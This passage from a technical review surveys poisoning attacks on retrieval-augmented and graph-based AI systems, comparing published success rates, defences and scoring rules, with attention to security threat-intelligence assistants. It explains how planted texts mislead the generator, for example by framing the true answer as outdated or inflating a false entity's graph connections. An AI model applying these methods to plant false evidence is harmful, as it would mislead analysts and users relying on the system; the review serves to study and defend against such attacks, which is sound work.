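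The retrieval model is also simpler than many current systems. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mainstream approach now combines vector and keyword search, and that a second model commonly re-ranks the results. A text that repeats the query should also do well in keyword search, but the similarity formulas cannot predict its position after re-ranking. GraphRAG needs a different analysis because an attacker can plant false relations between entities in the graph.

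The formulas don't cover the work of getting a document in and keeping it there, either. They assume the attacker can insert *N* texts without effort, but a moderator may reject a submission to an intelligence exchange, or a vendor may correct a record within hours. They also assume a single attacker. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) points to benchmarks in which several attackers compete over the same answers, and where success rates measured for one attacker alone can mislead. If two criminal groups each tried to blame the other for an intrusion, their passages would compete for the same *k* places.

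## Attack experiments on general question-answering collections

Most success rates quoted for poisoned security systems come from tests on general-knowledge questions. Researchers usually take these from three public collections: Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which use passages from Wikipedia, and MS MARCO, which uses passages from web pages. A typical question is how many episodes the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* had. The right answer is 23, and the attacker wants the system to answer 24.

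### Five planted texts per question

Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each collection and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They planted five texts per question, each consisting of the question and a short false passage. The retriever passed five passages to the generator. They first published the attack in 2024 and tested it on eight models, including PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now several generations old. The table gives results for the black-box version.

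| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine passages in the collection | 2.7 million | 5.2 million | 8.8 million |
| Correct answers before the attack (PaLM 2) | 70% | 80% | 83% |
| Attack success rate, PaLM 2 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Attack success rate, GPT-4 | 97% | 93% | 92% |
| Poisoned share of the retrieved passages | 96% | 100% | 89% |

The attack succeeded in large part because nearly all the passages that reached the generator were false (last row), so it rarely received any genuine evidence to counter them. The size of the collection hardly mattered, as the attack still succeeded on 94 to 100% of questions with 21 million passages from Wikipedia.

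Attacks succeeded less often when the retriever returned more genuine passages. When it returned 50 passages, at most a tenth could be poisoned, and the success rate on HotpotQA dropped to 41%. An agent that searched and reasoned over several steps gave the attacker's answer to 72% of queries from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS MARCO.

The researchers also planted the false passages without the copied question. These succeeded on 69% of queries from Natural Questions, 57% from MS MARCO and 100% from HotpotQA. A retriever will therefore often select a forged article that supports a false answer, even if the attacker has done nothing to raise its ranking.

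### One text per question

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* argues that an attacker can seldom plant enough texts to outnumber the genuine ones. Its attack, CorruptRAG, plants only one text, which describes the correct answer as outdated and the false answer as confirmed by the latest data. This exploits models' tendency to rely on recent information. One version uses a fixed template, and the other has a language model rewrite the template as ordinary prose.

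The researchers compared CorruptRAG with PoisonedRAG, limiting each to one text per question, with five passages retrieved. They also tested a planted instruction to give the false answer. The table shows success rates on 100 Natural Questions queries for models from 2023 and 2024.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 54% | 69% | 52% | 58% |
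| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 75% | 67% | 56% | 57% |
| Planted instruction | 76% | 85% | 67% | 78% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 90% | 97% | 89% | 94% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 94% | 95% | 85% | 93% |

The retriever selected the PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG texts at least 98% of the time, so the gap between the two attacks comes from how the generator used those texts. Even PoisonedRAG changed more than half the answers when one passage in five was poisoned. A language model used to screen the retrieved texts caught 95% of the planted instructions but only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts.

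CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer as well as the question. The researchers argue that an attacker can get the answer by asking the system beforehand, which would be difficult with an assistant that only a security team can use. But an intruder lying about their own operation would already know the truth. The poisoned text's claim that older information is out of date would also look normal among security advisories, which often replace earlier ones.

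### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks under common conditions in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Seven tried to make the system give a chosen wrong answer, three tried to make it refuse a chosen question, and three tried to make it refuse any question containing a trigger. The researchers used GPT-4o mini as the generator and excluded questions to which the system already gave the attacker's answer. Judging by the retrieval scores, they planted five texts per question, even for CorruptRAG.

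Several attacks did worse than their inventors had reported. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 97% in the original tests, and Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because the generator was different. Phantom, one of the trigger attacks, never succeeded in the main tests. Planting instructions, one of the simplest methods, had a success rate of 94%.

The researchers then added more passages containing correct answers, in medium and large amounts. In the original Natural Questions collection, most queries retrieved only one such passage. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with the medium addition and to 3% with the large one. The success rate of the rewritten version of CorruptRAG fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%. Most of this decline happened during retrieval, where PoisonedRAG's share of the retrieved passages dropped from 96% to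 48% and then 19%. This supports the earlier argument that it is harder to mislead a system about a well-documented threat than about a new one.

The table shows how seven defences performed on the original Natural Questions collection.

| Defence | Method | PoisonedRAG: attacker's answer | PoisonedRAG: correct answer | CorruptRAG, rewritten: attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 27% | 88% |
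| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before retrieval | 62% | 25% | 83% |
| InstructRAG | Asks the model to reason about which passages to trust | 57% | 39% | 62% |
| AstuteRAG | Resolves conflicts between the passages and the model's own knowledge | 58% | 39% | 69% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from passages separately, then combines the answers | 31% | 43% | 26% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes text with improbable wording | 60% | 27% | 89% |
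| Norm filter | Removes passages whose vectors have unusual lengths | 61% | 27% | 89% |
| TrustRAG | Filters suspicious passages, then resolves conflicts using the model's own knowledge | 5% | 68% | 4% |

The perplexity filter failed because a language model had written the false passages in normal English. TrustRAG did best by a wide margin, but it relies partly on what the model learned in training, which would not help with a new threat.

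A defence that works against one planted passage may fail against five. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested detectors that block an answer when the retrieval scores show unusual gaps or spread. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, two such detectors blocked 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's target. With five planted passages, they blocked none of the 96, probably because the passages were similar and scored so alike that none stood out.

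Zhang and colleagues also tested ten generators, including models from the GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 4 generation. All were vulnerable to some degree, but Claude was much less vulnerable than the others, especially when the attacker wanted a specific wrong answer. The choice of generator can therefore matter as much as an added defence.

### The effects of retriever, depth and copies

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tried to separate the effects of individual components. They tested all 432 combinations of two question collections, three retrievers, three retrieval depths, three arrangements of databases, four ways of splitting documents and two generators. For each question, they planted a false passage that repeated the question's key terms. They used regression to estimate how much each choice changed the attack success rate on average.

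| Change | Average effect on attack success rate |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as the generator instead of Llama 4 Scout | +17 percentage points |
| Graph-based retriever instead of keyword search | −14 points |
| Vector retriever instead of keyword search | −7 points |
| Adding a second, clean database | −4 points |
| Poisoning the second database as well | +6 points |

The generator had the largest effect. Llama 4 Scout declined to answer more often, which coincided with fewer successful attacks. How the researchers split the documents made almost no difference.

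Keyword search may have done worse partly because the attack passages were full of the question's words, which is what keyword search looks for. The graph-based retriever followed links between documents, which the attack did not try to forge. The graph-based retriever's advantage was also much clearer on MS MARCO than on HotpotQA.

The database results suggest that copying a false report into several feeds helps an attacker less than one might expect. Adding a second poisoned database raised the success rate by only about 2 points over a single poisoned database, probably because the second database also duplicated the genuine passages in the first. The attacker gained more from poisoning both databases when the alternative was leaving the second one clean.

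The number of planted texts can explain why experiments found different effects of retrieval depth. Pereira and colleagues found that retrieving five passages instead of two made a poisoned passage 9 points more likely to reach the generator. Zou and colleagues found that attack success fell once the retriever returned more passages than they had planted. If a single false passage ranks fourth, retrieving five passages instead of two includes it. But if the attacker's five texts already rank in the top five, retrieving more adds only other passages. These weaken the attack only if they contain the right answer, which is probably why Zhang and colleagues found that depth made little difference on the original Natural Questions collection, where correct passages were scarce.

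### A planted document that accepts the right answer

By autumn 2026, researchers were developing attacks that use a single document written to avoid contradicting the genuine sources. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Monologue, in which the document presents the correct answer as the historical record and then describes an official correction. The attacker first asks the target system six questions to learn which sources it relies on, then prepares the document offline and plants it once.

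The researchers compared Monologue with four other attacks, each limited to one document. One of these, AuthChain, supports its false answer with a chain of evidence attributed to authoritative institutions. The table shows success rates on 100 questions from each collection for Llama 3.1 8B (released in 2024) and Gemma 4 12B (released in 2026).

| Attack | Llama 3.1: Natural Questions | Llama 3.1: HotpotQA | Llama 3.1: MS MARCO | Gemma 4: Natural Questions | Gemma 4: HotpotQA | Gemma 4: MS MARCO |
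|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monologue | 82% | 82% | 40% | 58% | 74% | 24% |
| AuthChain | 58% | 63% | 33% | 63% | 75% | 30% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 65% | 49% | 60% | 61% | 67% | 42% |
| Planted instruction | 49% | 56% | 48% | 42% | 46% | 16% |
| PoisonedRAG | 34% | 33% | 14% | 39% | 47% | 12% |

The newer model, Gemma 4 12B, resisted planted instructions better, but it was no better at rejecting false facts from Wikipedia-style sources. PoisonedRAG and AuthChain succeeded slightly more often against it on both Wikipedia collections. Monologue lost its lead, and either AuthChain or CorruptRAG beat it on every collection. Because Gemma 4 12B is a small open model, these rates may not apply to the much larger commercial models of 2026.

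The preliminary questions may not be necessary. Without them, Monologue's success rate on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 fell from 82% to 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and on MS MARCO it did not fall. An attacker who cannot query a security team's private assistant might therefore succeed almost as often as one who can.

To measure side effects, Zhao and colleagues planted all 100 Natural Questions documents at once and asked 100 unrelated questions from the same collection. None of the planted documents reached the top five results for any of these questions. The system answered 62 of the questions correctly before the attack and 61 afterwards. With a sample of this size, the true rate of unwanted retrieval could be as high as 3.7%. As in Zou and colleagues' test, the unrelated questions were not close to the targets.

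### Rerankers and rival attackers

Many working systems re-order retrieved passages with a second model, called a reranker, which processes the question and each passage together. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) tested older attacks against two rerankers on 500 Natural Questions queries, with Llama 3 8B as the generator.

| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM reranker | ELECTRA reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
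| Planted instruction | 67% | 2% | 5% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 86% | 3% | 7% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85% | 27% | 27% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 73% | 35% | 32% |
| False passage without the copied question | 37% | 28% | 30% |

The rerankers removed most of the benefit of tricks that raise a text's rank. They did much less against a plain false passage, which was the weakest attack without reranking and roughly level with the best with it. A forged threat report that reads like a genuine one is more like that plain passage than like a text built around a copied question.

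These figures probably overstate the protection an ordinary reranker offers, because the researchers trained theirs on clean documents from the same collection. They also attached the target question to every candidate passage, so planting a copy of the question no longer helped the attacker. They then designed an attack for rerankers. It has a language model write a focused, confident passage, then alters about 1% of the text to raise its ranking. They report that it works well even with one planted document.

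Each of these experiments has only one attacker per question, so the success rates may not hold when several compete. If two groups plant different false answers, their passages displace each other from the retrieved results, so both groups' success rates should fall. The analyst may not benefit, since the planted passages could just as easily displace genuine ones.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

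Experiments with PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions have produced very different success rates. The table lists several, all without a defence.

| Experiment | Planted texts | Generator | How the researchers counted success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | PaLM 2 | Answer contains the target string | 97% |
| Dahal and Xiong | 5 | Llama 3 8B | Answer contains the target string | 92% |
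| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | GPT-4o mini | Verdict of a judge model | 62% |
| Dahal and Xiong | 1 | Llama 3 8B | Answer contains the target string | 64% |
| Dahal and Xiong | 1 | Llama 3 8B | Verdict of a judge model | 42% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Verdict of a judge model | 34% |

Dahal and Xiong's two rates for a single planted text come from the same saved answers, so the 22-point difference is due entirely to scoring. String matching counts an answer as a success if the attacker's target appears anywhere in it, even in a sentence that rejects the target. A judge model is a second language model used to determine whether the answer endorses the target.

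Zou and colleagues compared string matching with their own reading of the answers and found only small differences, such as 97% against 92% for GPT-4. The passages given to their models were almost all false, which made the models unlikely to discuss a second answer. When only one of five passages is false, a model is more likely to mention both answers, which makes string matching less reliable.

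Dahal and Xiong show how string matching can reverse the conclusion about a defence. They saved answers to 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage, both with and without their adaptation of TrustRAG. By string matching, the attacker's target appeared in 60 answers in both cases, so the defence seemed useless. It had removed the target from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others.

The researchers then read all 40 pairs of answers that had changed. They confirmed 16 of the 20 improvements, but only 6 of the 20 new failures. In the other 14, the defended system had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. When a judge model scored the full set, endorsements of the false answer fell from 35 without the defence to 11 with it.

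On Natural Questions, which defence came first depended on the scoring rule. String matching counted 42 successful attacks against an adaptation of RobustRAG and 46 against TrustRAG, whereas the judge counted 20 against the RobustRAG adaptation and 7 against TrustRAG.

In the HotpotQA comparison, the judge model was uncertain about 9 answers without the defence and 10 with it, and those answers were not necessarily safe. In a blind check of 100 outputs, it gave a definite verdict on the false answer in 69 cases and agreed with people in 64 of them. It was far less useful for deciding whether TrustRAG's answers were correct when the collection was not poisoned, because it could not decide in 147 of 200 HotpotQA cases. TrustRAG may therefore have avoided false answers partly by giving vague ones, which would leave a SOC analyst to do the research.

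A third measure of attack success counts every response that is not correct. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, 62% of responses under PoisonedRAG gave the attacker's answer and 27% gave the correct one. The remaining 11% were other errors or refusals, so the attack prevented a correct answer in up to 73% of cases. RobustRAG halved the share of responses giving the attacker's answer to 31%, but the share that were not correct fell only to 57%. This broader measure is the relevant one when an attacker only wants to keep defenders from the correct answer, rather than have an intrusion blamed on a particular group.

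Some successes would have occurred without poisoning. In Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA test, 17 of 100 answers contained the target string before the researchers planted anything. Of the 60 successes with one planted passage, 46 were on questions whose answers had not already contained the string.

### Differences from security data

The questions in these collections are short and usually have a single correct answer, which makes scoring relatively easy. Zou and colleagues chose such questions for that reason. A security assistant may have to list the vulnerabilities used in a campaign, summarise a report or justify closing an alert. An attacker could succeed by removing one item from a list or softening one sentence, and neither string matching nor a simple judge's verdict would measure such changes well.

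The attacker in these tests also knows the question in advance. PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 79 to 93% of questions after GPT-4 rephrased them, so the exact wording matters little. Context matters more, since Zhang and colleagues found that attacks became less effective in multi-turn conversations, where the system rewrites each question using earlier turns. Investigations often proceed this way, and an outsider would struggle to predict the later questions.

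Other differences could make security systems easier to deceive. Models have learned many of the answers to general-knowledge questions in training, and the wrong answers in these tests are often implausible. In one example from Zou and colleagues, the wrong answer names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. A false attribution of a cyberattack to a rival intelligence service would be harder to dismiss.

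There is no simple way to convert a success rate on Natural Questions into one for threat intelligence. Pereira and colleagues found that the collection and its interaction with the retriever were among the strongest influences on their results, even though both collections contained general-knowledge questions. Estimating the risk for a security team requires tests on security documents, such as the PoisonedRAG runs on cybersecurity questions described in the next section.

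## Attack experiments on a cybersecurity knowledge graph

In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the PoisonedRAG attack on about 300 questions about malware, attack techniques and countermeasures, using a knowledge base built from ATT&CK. The attack worked well against ordinary RAG but less well against GraphRAG, which retrieves from a graph of entities and relations. The researchers then designed GRAGPoison to attack the graph, and GraphRAG gave wrong answers to 96% of the questions. Later experiments with stricter scoring have mostly found lower success rates for this kind of attack, although none used security data.

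### How GraphRAG indexes and ranks text

Before anyone submits a query, GraphRAG splits the documents into chunks and uses a language model to list the entities in each chunk, such as Stuxnet (a worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment) and DLL injection (forcing a running program to load hostile code). The model also lists relations between entities, such as "Stuxnet uses DLL injection", and writes a description of each entity and relation. A clustering algorithm then groups closely connected entities into communities, and the model writes a summary of each community.

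The system's global search uses the community summaries to answer broad questions about the whole collection. Its local search, which Liang and colleagues tested, compares the query's embedding with the embedding of each entity's description and starts from the most similar entities, five in this experiment.

Local search then collects every relation that involves a selected entity. It ranks relations between two selected entities above those that involve only one, and orders each group using the entities' degrees (the number of relations each entity has). The top five relations go into the prompt. Local search also ranks communities by how many selected entities they contain, and adds relevant chunks of the original text to the prompt.

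A planted text can therefore reach the generator as a chunk, or through the descriptions and summaries that a language model derived from it.

### Questions built from ATT&CK

To build the knowledge base, Liang and colleagues picked attack techniques from ATT&CK at random and collected the malware that uses each one, along with methods for detecting and mitigating it. They put this information into fixed templates. GraphRAG extracted 2,500 entities and 986 relations from the resulting text.

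To create each question, they picked a random entity in this graph, then followed one relation to a second entity and another to a third. A language model turned the path into a question whose answer was the third entity. The question could name the first entity but not the second. For example, "How to mitigate the malware Stuxnet?" corresponds to a path from Stuxnet to DLL injection, then to Behavior Prevention on Endpoint, an ATT&CK mitigation. The system has to identify DLL injection as the technique before it can find the mitigation.

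Analysts ask questions like these, but the documents are much tidier than real threat intelligence. They all follow a template, and the collection contains no vendor reports, blog posts or logs that might contradict one another. The questions may also have more than one right answer, because malware often uses several techniques and a technique can have several mitigations.

### PoisonedRAG on ordinary and graph-based retrieval

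Liang and colleagues first tested the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, planting five texts for each question, each up to 30 tokens (words or parts of words) long. They also ran it on geographical and medical questions they built in a similar way, and on MuSiQue, a public set of multi-step general-knowledge questions. LightRAG is a simpler design that combines a graph with vector search. The graph systems used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The table shows the share of questions answered wrongly.

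| Questions | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |
| Medical | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Geographical | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |

The researchers think the graph weakens the attack in several ways. The model that extracts entities may leave out the important part of a planted text. If a chunk contains both a genuine statement and a false one, the model tends to record the genuine one. A false answer with few connections (low degree) also ranks below established entities such as DLL injection.

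They did not test these explanations separately, and their example casts some doubt on the last one. The example treats "User Training" as a new entity with few connections, but GraphRAG's unpoisoned answer to another question lists user training as a mitigation, so it was probably already in the graph.

Poisoning may not explain all of the difference. The success rate counts every wrong answer, and Liang and colleagues do not report how many questions each system got wrong before the attack. Because they built the questions from GraphRAG's own graph, GraphRAG was likely to do well on them. Ordinary RAG is often poor at combining facts from separate documents, so it may have answered more of the questions incorrectly even without an attack.

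A comparison in *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem. It counts only answers that supported the attacker's chosen answer, and gives a separate rate for questions the system had answered correctly before the attack. Averaged over three collections, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 78.3% of those questions with ordinary RAG, 31.5% with GraphRAG's local search and 8.3% with its global search. The graph therefore offers real protection against an attack designed for ordinary RAG.

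### One false relation, two wrong answers

PoisonedRAG plants a separate false answer for each question, while GRAGPoison changes a fact that several answers depend on. The attacker knows the target questions and can add text to the collection, but cannot see the existing documents or the graph.

The attacker first uses a language model to infer the reasoning behind each question. For example, "How to mitigate the malware Stuxnet?" and "How to detect the malware Stuxnet?" both depend on the technique that Stuxnet uses. This step was easier in the experiment than it would be in practice, because the prompt described the form of the knowledge graph path that each question came from.

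The attacker then looks for a small set of relations that covers all the questions. Let *R*_q be the set of relations needed to answer question *q*, and let *U* be the set of target questions not yet covered. At each step, the attacker chooses the relation that covers the most remaining questions:

*r* = argmax over *r′* of |{ *q* ∈ *U* : *r′* ∈ *R*_q }|

The attacker then removes the questions covered by *r* from *U* and repeats the process until none are left. Suppose relation A covers questions 1, 2 and 3, relation B covers 3 and 4, and relation C covers 4 and 5. The attacker picks A, then C, and does not need B. Finding the smallest set of relations that covers every question is an NP-hard problem called set cover, and no efficient method can guarantee a much better result than this greedy one.

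Next, the attacker writes a false version of each chosen relation. In the Stuxnet example, the attacker changes DLL injection to process hollowing (starting a legitimate program and replacing its code with hostile code) and keeps the rest of the wording. Questions about a relation usually resemble its description, so the system is likely to retrieve the false version even if it doesn't contain a copy of any question.

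On its own, the false relation would contradict the genuine one. The planted text therefore presents it as a later development, states that the old relation no longer holds and gives a reason for the change, such as a malware update. CorruptRAG similarly describes the correct answer as outdated.

Finally, the attacker adds supporting relations that link five more entities to both process hollowing and Stuxnet. One of them is process creation, presented as a way to detect process hollowing. These links increase the false entity's degree, which helps its relations rank higher. They also create a cluster of entities that GraphRAG is likely to select together, so the community containing them ranks higher too.

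One false relation affects two of GraphRAG's answers. When an analyst asks how to mitigate Stuxnet, GraphRAG now retrieves process hollowing as the current technique and recommends countermeasures for it. When asked how to detect Stuxnet, it recommends watching for process creation. However, if process hollowing had the same countermeasure as the original technique, changing the technique alone would not make the mitigation answer wrong.

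A person might also find the planted text in the example suspicious, because it has Stuxnet changing its technique in 2024, although researchers discovered the worm in 2010. A similar claim about malware still under development would be much easier to believe.

### Results on the cybersecurity questions

Liang and colleagues tested both attacks against GraphRAG, using either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B to write the planted texts.

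| Measure | PoisonedRAG, text by GPT-4o | GRAGPoison, text by GPT-4o | PoisonedRAG, text by Llama | GRAGPoison, text by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target questions answered wrongly | 68.4% | 96.4% | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| False relation appears in the answer | – | 96.4% | – | 97.3% |
| Clean accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Target questions per poisoned relation | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Planted tokens per target question | 138.4 | 116.5 | 184.5 | 103.8 |

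GRAGPoison did about equally well with either model, so the attacker did not need an expensive one. The attack also succeeded on 94.7% of cybersecurity questions against LightRAG and 98.4% against nano-GraphRAG, both lightweight versions of GraphRAG. On the other three collections, using text written by GPT-4o, its success rate against GraphRAG was between 75.8% and 89.2%.

The paper's figures show that GRAGPoison used 68% as much planted text as PoisonedRAG on the geographical questions, not 68% less, as its introduction claims. On the cybersecurity questions with GPT-4o, it used 84% as much. Each poisoned relation took about 268 tokens, nearly twice what PoisonedRAG needed for one question, so GRAGPoison saves text only when a relation affects at least two target questions.

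The 96.4% is also hard to interpret because the error rate without an attack is missing. PoisonedRAG's success rate against GraphRAG was also highest on the cybersecurity questions. The model may have known less about this subject and been easier to mislead, or it may have made more mistakes even without an attack.

The second row of the table is better evidence that the attack caused the errors. An unpoisoned system would be unlikely to state that Stuxnet uses process hollowing, yet the false relations appeared in 96.4% of answers. Even this measure is imperfect, because an answer can mention a claim without presenting it as true.

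Liang and colleagues also tested whether the attacker could make the system give a particular wrong answer. They made that answer one of the supporting entities, which linked the false relation directly to it. This succeeded on 95.0% of the cybersecurity questions and used 131.6 tokens per question. The comparison with PoisonedRAG is less reliable, because PoisonedRAG's success rates for chosen answers are identical to its rates for any wrong answer on all four collections. That could only happen if every wrong answer was the one the attacker wanted.

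One of the researchers' examples shows how hard these answers are to score. They asked GraphRAG how to mitigate Windows Credential Editor, a tool that steals login details from the memory of LSASS, a Windows security process. The original answer listed five kinds of measure, including protection for privileged processes and user training. The answer after the attack described the tool as now targeting the SAM database, where Windows stores local account credentials, and recommended multi-factor authentication, advanced encryption, regular audits and other general measures.

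An analyst could follow all of this advice without making the network less safe, but still miss the measures that would protect LSASS. The example also shows that an answer with several recommendations may include the attacker's chosen countermeasure by chance. Even when the attacker chooses the answer, it would therefore help to know how often the unpoisoned system gave that answer.

The clean accuracy of 100% means that poisoning changed none of the sampled answers to untargeted questions. Liang and colleagues chose these questions at random and compared key phrases in the answers before and after poisoning, so the score does not measure whether the answers were correct. The researchers do not state how many questions they sampled or how closely these resembled the targeted ones.

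Questions about related facts would be a harder test than a random sample, which could easily miss the attack's side effects. GRAGPoison is efficient because a false relation affects every question that depends on it, including questions the attacker never considered. In the Stuxnet example, someone who asked for a list of malware that uses process hollowing might find Stuxnet on it after the attack. Such side effects might also help defenders notice the poisoning.

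### The parts of the attack that matter most

Liang and colleagues removed parts of GRAGPoison one at a time to measure how much each contributed. In these tests, the attacker knew the true graph. This knowledge raised the success rate on the cybersecurity questions from 96.4% to 98.2% when GPT-4o wrote the texts. With Llama, it lowered the rate from 96.9% to 92.0%, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

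| Part removed | Change in success rate, cybersecurity | Average change, four collections |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the false relation is more recent | −32.9 points | −18.3 points |
| Reason for the change | −23.5 points | −11.6 points |
| Spreading the planted texts across chunks | −3.5 points | −4.2 points |
| Choosing a similar replacement entity | −2.6 points | −5.2 points |
| Explicit denial of the old relation | −1.1 points | −7.0 points |

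If its poisoned text had not claimed to be recent, GRAGPoison would have succeeded on about 65% of cybersecurity questions, slightly less than PoisonedRAG. Dates after the end of the model's training seem to make the model rely less on that training. This is a particular problem for security teams because attackers do change their techniques.

The supporting relations were also essential. Going from none to three raised the success rate by 40 to 60%, while going from five to ten added only about 1%. Extra copies of the same planted texts made little difference, which suggests GraphRAG had already extracted the false relations from the first copy.

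Five supporting relations may have been enough partly because the cybersecurity graph was sparse, with about 0.4 relations per entity. In a denser graph, where important entities have dozens of connections, an attacker might need more. The only test of scale used the MuSiQue dataset, where the attack's success rate fell from 92.5% with a quarter of the documents to 89.2% with all of them.

### Defences tested against GRAGPoison

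Most of the defences that Liang and colleagues tried had little effect, especially on the cybersecurity questions. Rewording each question in five ways did not lower the attack's success rate, because every version still led to the same entities and relations. Letting the model use its own knowledge alongside the retrieved text lowered the rate by 0.9 percentage points on the cybersecurity questions and by 5.8 points on the medical questions, where it helped most.

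They also generated three answers to each question and had a language model check whether the reasoning was consistent. This prevented roughly 10% of attacks on the geographical and medical questions but was ineffective on the cybersecurity ones. Such a check can fail because a system that has accepted a false relation can repeat the same wrong reasoning in every answer.

A perplexity filter could barely distinguish planted texts written by GPT-4o from genuine ones. It did somewhat better with texts by Llama, but catching 80% of them meant also flagging 60% of the genuine ones.

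The most successful defence gave every entry a trust score based on its source, with 5 out of 5 for clean sources and 3 out of 5 for questionable ones. On MuSiQue, this reduced the attack's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7%. The researchers did not report a result for the cybersecurity questions, and their labels were more accurate than a security team could expect because they knew which texts they had planted. A low score for unfamiliar sources might also lead the system to discount the first accurate report of a new threat.

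Liang and colleagues argue that passage-by-passage defences such as RobustRAG and TrustRAG do not carry over directly to GraphRAG, where one prompt mixes chunks, entities, relations and summaries that may each draw on several documents.

### Later tests with stricter scoring

Chen and colleagues retested GRAGPoison in their work on KEPo, a newer attack. They used three collections: stories and medical questions from a GraphRAG benchmark, and MuSiQue. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the attacker's choice. HippoRAG 2 is another graph-based system. The table gives average success rates on questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack.

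| Retrieval system | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 78.3% | 78.4% | 74.3% | 77.7% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 31.5% | 52.1% | 48.6% | 63.1% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 8.3% | 18.7% | 9.2% | 27.1% |
| LightRAG, local search | 30.7% | 49.9% | 47.2% | 60.6% |
| LightRAG, global search | 22.9% | 36.0% | 34.2% | 42.5% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 42.6% | 47.3% | 41.5% | 58.8% |

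GRAGPoison's average success rates combine very different results from different collections. With GraphRAG's local search, and counting all questions, it succeeded on 80.2% of the MuSiQue questions, not far below the 89.2% that Liang and colleagues reported. On the story and medical questions, the rates were only 52.4% and 28.7%. The high rates in the original experiments may therefore depend on questions that shared relations and had short, clear reasoning paths, as the cybersecurity questions did.

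CorruptRAG did slightly better than GRAGPoison on average with every system in the table, although it was designed for ordinary RAG. Both attacks present the correct answer as out of date, whereas PoisonedRAG only presents a false answer as true. Together with the ablation results, this suggests that calling the correct answer out of date contributes at least as much to GRAGPoison's success as its use of the graph.

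KEPo develops the same idea further. The attacker asks the target system the question, takes a fact from its answer and has a language model invent a dated sequence of events leading from that fact to the false one. Chen and colleagues explain the effect through conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a new text *Y* is to a model that has already read the known facts *X*:

C-PPL(*Y* | *X*) = *p*(*Y* | *X*)^(−1/|*Y*|)

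Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the text and |*Y*| is the text's length in tokens. A false claim that contradicts known facts has high perplexity. Putting a believable sequence of events before it lowers the average surprise per token. The derivation assumes that the invented events are easier for a model to predict than the bare false claim.

The results support the explanation. With LightRAG's local search, KEPo succeeded on 63.3% of the story questions, but on only 36.6% when the researchers removed the invented sequence of events. Changing the generator to Gemini, Claude 4, Qwen3 or Llama 3.1 made little difference. With Claude 4, the attack still succeeded on 58% to 76% of questions, even though Claude had been much less vulnerable than other models in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues.

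An attacker may not need to add whole documents. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes attacks that change a few words in existing text so that the language model extracts the wrong graph. One attack targeted specific answers and succeeded more than 93% of the time. Another fragmented the whole graph, reducing accuracy from 95% to 50% by changing less than 0.05% of the text. *LogicPoison*, by Xiao, Chen and colleagues, also attacks the logical connections in the graph instead of adding false content. To edit existing text, an attacker would need to control a source that the system already imports, such as a page on a vendor's website.

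### A November 2026 test with LightRAG

The strictest test of a GRAGPoison-style attack comes from a master's thesis on British building regulations, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026). It compares attacks on the text of a LightRAG system with attacks on its graph, using 150 questions about rules such as the minimum width of a staircase. Each attack planted five passages per question, and a 2026 version of DeepSeek generated the answers. An attack counted as successful only if, in at least two of three attempts, the answer contained the attacker's value, left out the correct one and was not a refusal.

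The text attack, modelled on PoisonedRAG, succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions, and the graph attack on 22. This was the opposite of the preregistered prediction, but the difference is too small to show that text attacks are generally better. The comparison also does not show whether LightRAG is safer than ordinary RAG, because both attacks targeted a system with a graph.

The scoring rule explains part of the gap between these results and the original 96%. The correct value was missing from about 51% of answers affected by the graph attack, but the attacker's value had replaced it in only about 17%. An attacker who only wanted to prevent a correct answer would count most of these errors as successes. Without an attack, only 6 of 444 scored answers contained none of the required values.

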